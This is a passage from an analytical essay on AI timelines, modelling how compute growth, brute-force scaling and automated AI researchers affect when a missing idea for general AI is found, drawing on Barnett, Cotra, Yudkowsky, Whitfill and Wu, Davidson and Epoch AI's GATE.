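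The counts also allow a rough estimate of α, though this estimate is not Barnett's. Between 10^20 and 10^24 FLOP, the number of innovations within reach rises by a factor of 2.6. If the rate of discovery rose in the same proportion, α would be about 0.1. But this estimate includes only the benefit of larger experiments. A field with ten times the compute could instead run ten times as many experiments of the same size, and the catalogue does not show how much that would help.

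Barnett acknowledges that papers seldom describe failed experiments, so researchers must have used more compute than he counts. He also acknowledges that they might have managed with less if compute had been scarce, and that his figures exclude earlier work that an innovation builds on, later tests in larger models, unpublished methods at closed companies, and everything that happens after pretraining.

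Among innovations that took a noticeable amount of computation, the amount grew 2.53-fold a year. This could mean that the remaining ideas are harder to find, as the growth model assumes, or just that researchers use whatever chips they have. The largest training runs grew faster, about fourfold a year. At those rates, the experiments behind a typical innovation shrink tenfold relative to the largest runs every five years. If the trend for innovations continues, the median one will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a compute limit at that level could slow progress.

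### How much the ideas gained from scale

The best measurements of payoff come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from Ho and colleagues' (2024) estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and investigates which ideas produced the gain.

The first experiments compared small models with and without various modern components. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and some made almost no difference. The full set, including the switch to transformers from the older LSTM design, which reads text one word at a time, gave a gain of only 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the components' benefits partly overlap.

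They then trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. As compute C increases, a model's prediction error falls towards a minimum that no model can beat. The part of the error above that minimum shrank in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. An LSTM therefore needs a growing multiple of the transformer's compute to reach the same error. The two exponents imply that this multiple grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles each time C increases tenfold.

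The gain would be about 77 at the scale of typical models in 2017 and 352 at the scale of those in 2023. Both figures are extrapolations, the second over roughly five orders of magnitude. A transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017 had almost the same exponent as a modern one, which suggests that those improvements help about equally at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent advance, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Developers call it the Chinchilla rule, after the model that DeepMind used to test it in 2022. It contributes a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023, and everything else besides the transformer contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together with the transformer's factor, these give a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account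 for 88% of that total.

That total is very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. Few people have tried to tune large LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The finding that two ideas account for most of the gain is more robust, since it held in every variation tested.

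One of their smaller factors, an assumed constant gain of 2 from mixture of experts, may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies in which the gain increases with scale. The estimated gain is 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 at only 10^20 FLOP in the other.

These results complicate the notion of effective compute. If an idea's gain depends on scale, no single efficiency factor is right for both small and large systems. *GATE* (2025), which presents Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, acknowledges that using a single factor is a simplification.

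The record of algorithmic progress is also a poor count of discoveries, because measured efficiency can improve through scale alone. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods improves in efficiency by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM. The improvement disappears if the baseline is a slightly older kind of transformer. Davidson's exchange rate between compute and researcher-years rests on a similar efficiency measurement for image classifiers, so some of the gains it attributes to researchers may have come from scale.

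Better training data accounts for some of the progress too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting models on fairly easy questions. At 10^19 FLOP, better data brought a gain of 12 and better designs a gain of 3.7. They think the new designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which experiments of this size cannot measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

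### When small experiments are enough

The transformer brought by far the largest gain of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and it was among those that took the least compute to find. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The experiments behind the Chinchilla rule took about 10^23 FLOP, roughly 2,600 times as much, for a gain of 3.7. How much an idea helps at scale is evidently a poor guide to how much compute it takes to find.

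The Chinchilla rule is nonetheless a good example of an idea that small experiments failed to produce. It replaced an earlier rule by Kaplan and colleagues, who reached the wrong answer partly because their models were too small. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may make small models worse and large ones better, and that researchers would discard these methods before testing them at the size where they help.

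The commenter on Josephson's post thinks careful work can often avoid this mistake. If a method's benefit changes regularly with scale, researchers can measure it at several small sizes and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of its compute. This kind of extrapolation requires a measure that already changes smoothly in small models, such as prediction error.

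Forethought describes another way compute could speed up discovery. When an idea's advantage grows with scale, even a clumsy version eventually outperforms existing methods. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, someone who built a bad one might find it 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than 1,000 times as a good one would be, and would almost certainly notice. On a small machine, the same clumsy version might look no better than a well-tuned LSTM. More compute would therefore make researchers less dependent on good judgement, and α would be above zero even for ideas that a skilled team could find with little compute.

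### Three cases

Convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, are the standard example of an idea that came before the hardware it needed. Kunihiko Fukushima described such a network in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits. Banks used convolutional networks to read cheques in the 1990s, but the networks could not yet recognise everyday objects in photographs.

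AlexNet, which Sutskever helped to build, achieved that in 2012. It trained for five to six days on two video-game graphics cards, which could have performed at most about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP in that time. The cards went on sale in 2010. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that AlexNet learned from, had come out only a year earlier, and AlexNet also used some newer training techniques. Of the things AlexNet needed, sufficient compute therefore arrived last or nearly last, about twenty years after LeCun's demonstration, but a shortage of data might have caused much the same delay.

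This fits a general pattern that the AI researcher Rich Sutton described in 2019. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) summarises his argument that breakthroughs in AI have come more often from simple methods that can use more compute than from systems with hand-built knowledge. An observer in 2000 who took the slow progress in image recognition as proof of a missing idea would have been mostly wrong, because the main idea had already been published.

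The compute needed to find the transformer was arguably available five years before the idea was. Sanderson and colleagues put the compute for the smaller of the two original models, published in June 2017, at 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 could in principle have done that much arithmetic in twelve days, although their small memory would have made it difficult. The larger model took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and translated about as well as an earlier set of models that had used 1.2 × 10^21. Translation researchers therefore had a compute overhang, since they were already using about fifty times what the new idea required.

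Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so the transformer was already three years old by the time a developer used enough compute to build a system like GPT-3.

Reasoning models are harder to classify. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, having used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The main ingredients were older. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google had improved a language model by training it on its own written explanations, keeping only those that led to correct answers.

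One explanation for the delay is that the underlying language models were not yet good enough. A model that never solves a problem never earns a reward, so it learns nothing. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that the method began to work partly because ordinary language models had started to succeed often enough on their own. If so, the idea came before there was enough compute, since larger training runs account for much of the improvement in those models. Forethought also thinks the method probably depends on scale, but says the evidence is only suggestive. No one has measured the method's gain at different scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

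The history of OpenAI's models suggests a different order, in which a good enough model came before a working method. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and made eighteen months of progress by improving the later stages of training. Since GPT-4o could support that much further progress, it was probably more than good enough when the method arrived. GPT-4o was only four months old when o1 appeared, but GPT-4 had come out in March 2023. If GPT-4 would also have been good enough, the method came up to a year and a half after the model it needed.

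| | Main idea | Demonstration | Large payoff | Arrived last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980s | 1989, digits | 2012, photographs | Compute, together with data |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017, translation | 2020, GPT-3 | The idea for translation, compute for GPT-3 |
| Reasoning models | 2022 or earlier | 2024 | 2024 onwards | Unclear |

Reasoning models also give some reason to doubt that the hazard follows a power of compute, with α as the exponent. That formula assumes every increase in compute makes discovery a little easier. But reinforcement learning may give no useful signal until a model sometimes succeeds. If so, experiments below that level are almost worthless, and the hazard stays close to zero until compute passes a certain point, then rises quickly. This pattern is closer to Davidson's late start.

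### From past ideas to a missing one

All this evidence comes from ideas that worked. Barnett's catalogue can't include an idea whose discovery takes more compute than anyone has had, or one that researchers dropped because it looked bad in a small test. Leaving these out makes discovery look less dependent on compute than it is. The commenter on Josephson's post notes a similar bias in the most famous examples, because very large improvements are easy to notice and so researchers tend to find them early and in small experiments.

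Published figures also have a bias in the other direction. They record the compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. A team with a thousand chips will usually run its experiments on all of them, even if ten would have been enough.

The missing idea may also not resemble the ideas in these studies. Nearly all of those improved a method that already worked, and researchers could test each one by checking whether it lowered a language model's prediction error. The missing idea may have no such test. If it concerns learning over months on a job, for instance, a short experiment on a small model might show nothing, and α could be large or the hazard could have a sharp step.

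Or the missing idea could take unusually little compute to test. Sutskever complains that models need far more examples than people do. A principle that fixed this should show up in a small model that learns a simple task from a handful of examples, and researchers have had enough compute to try that for many years. In that case α would be close to zero, and the long wait would be evidence that the idea is hard to find for reasons other than compute.

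### What the evidence allows for α

The few available numbers concern ordinary algorithmic progress. The count from Barnett's catalogue gives about 0.1 for the effect of larger experiments alone. The commenter on Josephson's post guesses that the same number of researchers with a fifth of the compute would make progress about half as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.43. The commenter gets the same figure from the survey behind AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* mentions a calculation with an exponent of about two-thirds. The last three figures are guesses or modelling assumptions.

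The exponent α may not be constant either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute, and two versions of their model produced opposite results. If researchers can't, α is large when compute is scarce and shrinks once there is more compute than they can use.

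With an exponent of 0.43 and compute growing fourfold a year, the rate of discovery would rise about twentyfold in five years if ideas stayed equally hard to find. The usual estimates instead show efficiency growing at a fairly steady rate of about threefold a year. An exponent of 0.43 could still be right, because ideas may have become harder to find about as fast as compute made the search easier. If so, growing compute will sharply raise the hazard only if the missing idea, unlike the others, does not become harder to find.

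In the running example, a constant hazard (α = 0) gives a median wait of 9.9 years for the idea and a 70% chance that the idea arrives after the compute. With an α of 0.43, these fall to 3.2 years and 11%. The evidence does not rule out either value for a missing idea, or anything in between, so a forecaster should spread her probability over the whole range. She should also leave some probability for a hazard that stays near zero until compute reaches a certain level.

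Researchers could collect better data on ordinary progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. Randomizing would separate the effect of compute from the effects of better researchers and data, which well-funded teams also tend to have. The experiment would measure α for improvements that a team can make while it runs, and this may differ from α for an idea that the whole field has failed to find.

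## When an idea lowers the amount of compute required

So far we have assumed that general AI needs both the missing idea and enough compute. But a developer who keeps buying larger machines might eventually build it by brute force, without the idea. How realistic this is depends on how much compute the idea would save.

### Curves of equal capability

On a chart of algorithmic knowledge against training compute, a curve joins all the combinations that produce equally capable systems. The curve for general AI shows how much more compute a developer needs to make up for knowing less.

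In the joint model the curve is L-shaped, because the two inputs work only in fixed proportions. Past the corner, more compute doesn't help without the idea. The curve for effective compute is gentler. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, so a developer whose algorithms are half as efficient needs twice the compute. If knowledge and compute were near-perfect substitutes, their contributions would add up, and a developer could make up for a large gap in knowledge with fairly little extra compute.

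Economists have a textbook formula that covers all three cases, the constant-elasticity function:

Y = [w × A^ρ + (1 − w) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is capability, A is knowledge and C is compute, in units where A = 1 and C = 1 together are just enough for general AI. The weight w sets how much knowledge counts relative to compute, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising developer would change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. σ is 0 when the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, 1 in the multiplicative form, and infinite when the inputs are perfect substitutes.

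Nobody has estimated σ for a missing idea. With equal weights, the formula gives these multiples of the usual compute for a developer who knows too little:

| σ | Half the knowledge | A tenth of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2/3 | 2.9 | No amount is enough |
| 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

When σ is below 1, there is a minimum level of knowledge below which no amount of compute is enough. With a σ of 2/3, that minimum is a quarter of the usual level. So someone who thinks the idea is strictly indispensable is claiming that σ is below 1 and that researchers are still under the minimum. If σ is 1 or more, some finite amount of compute is enough at any level of knowledge above zero, and the disagreement is about how much compute that is.

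Better ideas have replaced some compute in real systems. Josephson points out that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. He credits better algorithms, including mixture of experts and less precise arithmetic. If ideas account for the whole elevenfold gap, they saved the equivalent of about 1.7 years of growth in training compute at the running example's rate.

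The multiplicative form is too simple even here. It gives an idea the same value at every scale, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their assumptions were relaxed.

### A second route to general AI

A forecast about a single missing idea needs only two points on the curve, the compute required with the idea and the compute required without it. Let T_brute be the date on which developers can afford the larger amount. General AI then arrives by whichever route is ready first:

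T = min(T_brute, max(T_idea, T_compute))

Suppose in the running example the brute-force threshold is 10^36 FLOP, a million times the threshold with the idea. Training compute reaches it in year 15. In 30% of cases, someone finds the idea before year 5 and has to wait for enough compute. In 35%, someone finds it between years 5 and 15, and general AI follows at once. In the remaining 35%, nobody has found it by year 15, and brute force produces general AI that year.

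The mean arrival time falls from 15.1 years to 10.1. The median stays at 9.9 because the second route shortens only the long waits. It limits the wait to at most 15 years, whereas without it there is a 10% chance that general AI takes more than 33.

This depends on compute continuing to grow fast. If growth slows from 0.6 OOMs a year to 0.15 after year 5, developers need another 40 years to add the last six OOMs, so brute force becomes possible in year 45 instead of year 15. It then comes before the idea in only 4% of cases, and the mean returns to 14.5 years, almost what it was when the idea was necessary. The table shows results for other thresholds.

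| Brute-force threshold | Steady growth: brute force first | Steady growth: mean arrival | Slowdown: brute force first | Slowdown: mean arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 50% | 8.0 years | 17% | 12.6 years |
| 10^36 FLOP | 35% | 10.1 years | 4% | 14.5 years |
| 10^43 FLOP | 15% | 12.9 years | 0.2% | 15.0 years |
| None | 0% | 15.1 years | 0% | 15.1 years |

Here the slowdown makes brute force less likely because the chance of finding the idea stays at 7% a year. If discoveries instead come with new compute, as in the growth model, the slowdown delays both routes equally. With a threshold of 10^36, brute force still arrives first in 35% of cases, but the mean rises to 25.3 years.

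### One large idea or several small ones

Some forecasters think algorithms and compute mostly trade off against each other, so it is a mistake to look for a single missing idea. In their view, researchers find many improvements that each somewhat reduce the compute general AI requires, and general AI arrives once the growing supply of compute meets that lower requirement.

The running example can be changed to fit this view by replacing the one idea that saves a factor of a million with six that save a factor of ten each. Assume that researchers make steady progress through them, lowering the requirement by 0.42 OOMs a year. This is the average rate at which the single idea would lower it at the start (7% of six OOMs). Without any of the ideas, developers are nine OOMs short of the brute-force threshold. Growing compute and the falling requirement together close that gap in year 8.8.

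The mean with a single idea was 10.1 years, so the two views give similar average dates, but they differ much more in how uncertain the date is. With one large idea, general AI could arrive anywhere between years 5 and 15, and a forecaster couldn't tell when by watching compute. If there are many small ideas instead, the forecaster can measure the compute requirement as it falls. A slowdown after year 5 also causes a shorter delay in that case, with arrival in year 11.8, because the small improvements continue.

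On the opposing view, brute force takes so much compute that it can't replace a missing idea in practice. In *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on the dispute over Cotra's report, Scott Alexander gives the example of a program that plays Go perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. This would take vastly more compute than exists in the world, but it means that, in a sense, all later research on Go only reduced the compute needed for something already possible. Alexander also imagines a Victorian scientist who argues that ships can already reach space, since one could stand a long enough ship on its end and climb it. Calling rocketry an efficiency improvement on ships would be technically defensible, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the first Moon landing.

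### Yudkowsky's criticism of biological anchors

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is largely an argument about this threshold. It is an invented dialogue in which he debates Moravec and a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer. His opponents' replies in the essay are therefore his own guesses at what they would say, but Cotra and several others answered in the comments.

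He says the date of general AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute it takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed, and almost nothing is known about the third. General AI arrives when the compute required, which falls as knowledge grows, drops to the level of the compute available, which is rising. He thinks Moravec and Cotra both estimated the wrong quantity, because an AI will use computation very differently from a brain or from evolution. Similarly, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects general AI to arrive when computers can run on that much power.

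Yudkowsky accepts that knowledge and compute trade off in principle. He suggests that with 1960s knowledge and an unlimited computer, the least compute-intensive way to get general AI might have been to simulate evolution, at around 10^43 operations. He says the estimate fell by ten orders of magnitude once researchers had gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors. He adds that a textbook from the far future might explain how to build general AI on a home computer from 1995. He uses the biological figures only to show that the compute requirement changes, and considers both bad guides to when general AI will arrive.

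Yudkowsky rejects the idea that algorithmic progress lowers the compute required at a steady rate. Cotra's best guess was that it halves the requirement every two to three years. By his reckoning, this implies that algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, which has two consequences he finds implausible. Researchers should have been able to play professional-level Go with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. They should also have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute, without using transformers or anything invented after 2017.

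Yudkowsky's best evidence is that older methods often could not make use of more compute. In 2007 the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. Yudkowsky explains that the team didn't train one much larger model, as an engineer might today, because wider networks helped little at the time and deeper ones didn't work. Averaging was about the best anyone could do with extra compute.

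He suspected that the same was true of the methods of 2021. He thought the exact GPT design, if scaled up to Cotra's estimate for a human-sized system, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. If so, no amount of compute would be enough for that design, and T_brute would never come.

### Whether the calculation is an upper limit

In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper limit on when general AI will arrive. If a known method would work with a certain amount of compute, general AI should arrive by the time that amount becomes affordable, and a better idea can only make it arrive sooner.

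Yudkowsky replies that the method may not work at all. His opponent objects that Yudkowsky can't say both that the method might fail at any scale and that 2050 is predictably too late, because the second claim depends on the first being false. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that." He now says that the biological estimate carries almost no information about the date and, separately, that he expects general AI to come sooner.

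The two-route formula supports the same conclusion. A forecast based on brute force alone is sure to err on the late side only if brute force would work. Yudkowsky's early dates therefore require a high discovery hazard, not just doubt about scaling. He did think the hazard was high, since he expected at least one more large change of method if the field had until 2050. According to *Biological Anchors*, he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Cotra's report gave only a 10% chance by 2031.

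### What Cotra meant by a requirement

Cotra answered in the comments that Yudkowsky's tests used a stricter definition than hers. To define the compute required in a given year, she imagines a good research team, about the size of AlphaGo's, with two to five years and an almost unlimited budget to solve the task. The requirement is the compute in the team's cheapest plan, and the team may modify existing algorithms. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more compute, and the GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more, but she wasn't sure of the exact ratios.

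This is a reasonable definition, and it partly answers the objection about Go. It also includes part of the search for ideas in the compute requirement, because anything a rich, competent team would discover in a few years counts as brute force. A missing idea is then one that such a team would probably fail to find, and such ideas are rarer than methods nobody has published yet. Forecasters who disagree about whether an idea is missing may only be making different assumptions about how ingenious the imaginary team is.

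Carl Shulman, Sandberg's co-author on the software-limited transition, defended the emphasis on compute by arguing that it had grown by many orders of magnitude while research labour had grown by only a few, and that on plausible accounts compute had contributed more to progress. He added that much software work consists of finding algorithms that suit the latest hardware. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that algorithms can improve even when labour is held constant, because a fixed number of researchers keep making discoveries. She doubted that 1960s chatbots could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

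Mark Xu suggested a way to reconcile the two. In his account, each algorithm improves with more compute up to a point, after which the returns shrink quickly. New algorithms matter mainly because their range extends further, which lets progress continue at roughly the old rate. Kosoy pointed out that this assumes researchers find the next algorithm soon after they have the compute for it.

People who say that compute is what matters may believe that today's methods would work if scaled up enough, which implies a low brute-force threshold. Or they may agree with Yudkowsky that today's methods will stop yielding progress, but expect replacements to be found whenever there is enough compute, which implies a high discovery hazard. Both beliefs lead to a forecast that tracks compute, but a forecast based on the second fails if one replacement is unusually hard to find.

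### Evidence from chess

Chess is a useful test because programmers can run old engines on new computers and new engines on old ones. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed fixing a level of play and measuring how much compute each engine needs to reach it, which gives a curve of equal capability.

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke reports that Stockfish 8, a modern engine, would play at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimates that better algorithms gave the same gain as about ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude more compute.

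In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano used Hippke's results to estimate that a team with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, and that modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of a thousand. But better algorithms mattered more than better hardware for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old algorithms basically can't reach it with any amount of compute.

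At the lower level, compute and ideas replaced each other at a moderate rate, but at the higher level the curve was close to vertical, so extra compute could barely replace ideas. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about brute force more than it supports a fixed rate of exchange between the two, though chess is a narrow game and extra compute may help more in other kinds of AI. A trade-off measured on today's systems may also not hold for a much more capable one. Known ideas have mostly reduced the compute required by a factor of between two and a few hundred, so assuming a factor of a million is a guess.

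### Where the threshold might lie

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on the essay that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough to build transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020, and that Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. He thought Yudkowsky's objection was a reason to adjust the probabilities in Cotra's model, not to discard the model. Kosoy thought the compute required might be "truly astronomical".

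A forecaster can include both opinions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough without the idea, and a 50% chance that no affordable amount is. In the running example, training compute reaches 10^35 FLOP in year 13.3. General AI then arrives by brute force, without the idea, in about 20% of cases. It takes 12.3 years on average, roughly midway between the forecasts based on each opinion alone.

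Events since 2021 have gone against Yudkowsky's guess about GPT-3. AI systems have become far more capable than GPT-3, and Astral Codex Ten's retrospective finds that Cotra's assumptions held up in most cases where her contemporaries challenged them, although her forecast date did not.

This is good evidence that scaling could go much further than he expected, but nobody tested his exact claim, because developers changed their methods as well as scaling them up. One change was mixture of experts, which Yudkowsky had used as an example of an idea that could upset Cotra's calculation, though he didn't expect it to succeed. Forethought cites compute savings of 7 to 20 times from it, more than the factor of 3 to 6 that Cotra's rate of progress would give in five years. Yudkowsky was right that such ideas would come faster than Cotra assumed, but this one improved the existing approach and reduced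 the compute that brute force needed.

### When a better method saves no time

A breakthrough idea can leave the arrival date of general AI unchanged. For example, a method that addressed Sutskever's complaint by learning from fewer examples could need so much more compute per example that training used as much in total as before.

Suppose the brute-force system has to learn from 10^15 words and uses 10^21 FLOP on each, for a total of 10^36. A new method learns as much from 10^10 words but uses 10^26 FLOP on each. It is 100,000 times more sample-efficient, but it also needs 10^36 FLOP in total. Developers have enough compute for either method in year 15, so finding the new one doesn't change the date.

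An idea that lowers the amount of compute required for general AI can bring it forward by at most the time compute takes to grow from the lower requirement to the original one. If the new method needed 10^35 FLOP, it could save at most 1.7 years. On average it would save about one year, because researchers might not find the method in time.

If developers run out of examples before they run out of compute, the missing idea could be a method that learns from a few cases, even if it saves no compute on tasks where examples are plentiful. Computers can generate practice problems in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but they can't easily generate thousands of realistic records of someone learning a job over several years. For abilities that require such records, extra compute may be no substitute for a method that needs fewer of them.

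## When AI systems look for the missing idea

So far, compute has helped the search for the missing idea by letting researchers run experiments. If an AI system can read papers, write code and interpret results, compute can also provide more researchers, because a developer with more chips can run more copies of the system.

Using AI systems to look for the missing idea could raise the discovery hazard far more than cheaper experiments do, or hardly at all. The effect depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, and on whether AI systems are good at the part of research that the missing idea requires.

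### Adding AI labour to the search

Research effort R now has three inputs: human labour L, AI labour N and experiment compute E.

R = F(L + N, E)

AI labour (N) is the total compute set aside for running AI researchers, divided by the compute each one needs. If the total grows fourfold a year and better algorithms cut each researcher's needs to a third every year, N grows twelvefold a year, much faster than any company can hire people.

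The constant-elasticity function from the last section can stand in for F, with σ now measuring how easily labour replaces experiments. With equal weights on labour and experiments, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows (the numbers are illustrations):

| σ | 10 times the labour, same experiments | 1,000 times the labour, same experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5.5 | 500 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
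| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 1/2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the discovery hazard rises in proportion to research effort and σ is 1, a thousandfold increase in labour cuts the median wait for the idea from 9.9 years to under four months. If σ is 1/2, the hazard can't exceed 14% a year, so the median wait can't fall below about five years however many AI researchers there are. Assuming proportionality is generous, since many researchers will try the same things.

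AI labour is still useful when σ is low, because experiment compute is growing too. If that compute grows fourfold a year, a fixed human staff has 16 times as much after two years. With σ at 1/2, this raises research effort only 1.9-fold, because the staff can't make good use of it all. If AI labour also raises total labour 16-fold, research effort rises 16-fold. Adding AI researchers therefore helps a lot while labour is scarcer than compute, and much less once it isn't.

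Adding N to L also assumes that an AI researcher can do a person's whole job. If AI systems can only do the engineering, people still have to do the rest. Someone who spends three-quarters of her time on engineering could work at most four times as fast, even if the engineering took no time.

### Can labour replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much more compute per researcher AI companies used as compute got cheaper relative to wages:

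ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The data are 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. Fitting this equation gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

Their other version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest systems. That number is research compute divided by training compute, with an allowance for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean the two inputs have to be used in fixed proportions.

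The two versions interpret the same history differently. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per researcher, which suggests that compute can substitute for researchers. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of making do with more researchers, which suggests that research needs both.

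Neither estimate is secure. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it changed the result completely. The estimate of 2.58 also falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and drops below 1, to 0.89, when compute prices are calculated differently.

The near-frontier version has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, a press report that OpenAI's was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The model therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to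 experiments and 10% to final training runs. Part of the difference between the two figures may come from a broader definition of an experiment. A proportional error in the ratio would harm the estimate only if it changed over the decade.

Which of the two versions fits a missing idea depends on how large an experiment must be to show that the idea works. If a small model is enough, as it was for the transformer, cheap compute allows many more useful experiments, and careful researchers can choose among them. If the benefit appears only in models near frontier scale, a million AI researchers may end up waiting for the same few training runs.

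Whitfill and Wu also derive how σ affects whether an intelligence explosion can happen on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and progress explodes if their extra work outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments limits research effort. Progress could then explode only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a human research team of constant size would set off an explosion on its own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

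### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson built an early formal model of automated AI research in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy. He defines takeoff as the time from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can automate all of them.

He starts by estimating how much compute would have been enough to train general AI with 2020 algorithms. His median is 10^36 FLOP, which happens to match the illustrative brute-force threshold in the last section. As the effective compute of the largest training run rises, AI takes over more tasks, including some in chip design and algorithm research. This speeds up both kinds of research, which raises effective compute further, though the tasks AI can't yet do limit the speedup.

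Davidson's best guess is that automating all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them. In his best-guess scenario, closing that gap would take about 12 years with human effort alone, but takes about five with help from AI systems.

This model cannot represent a missing idea. It assumes that general AI comes from improving and scaling up current methods, and that capability rises continuously with research effort. As in Cotra's definition, the requirement already includes whatever ideas experts would find in two to five years. A reader who thinks a harder idea is missing can only raise the requirement, and the model would then have AI systems reduce it steadily, like any other requirement. Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress, and he adjusted his final probabilities by eye to allow for them.

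### GATE

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model, has three parts. The first turns investment in chips, factories and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into automation. More training compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and more compute for running the systems supplies more digital workers for those tasks. The third calculates how much the economy then produces. Part of that output is reinvested in AI, so better AI leads to more spending on chips and research.

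This feedback runs through the whole economy, so it is slower than AI systems improving their own algorithms. GATE also includes adjustment costs, because chip factories take time to build, and it limits the energy available for computing.

Progress in GATE is also smooth, because the model counts all algorithmic progress as growth in effective compute. An optional component comes a little closer to representing a missing idea by letting investors be unsure how much compute automation needs and revise their beliefs as they watch results. If automation comes later than they expected, they raise their estimate of the compute required, but they can't attribute the delay to a missing idea instead.

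### The AI Futures model

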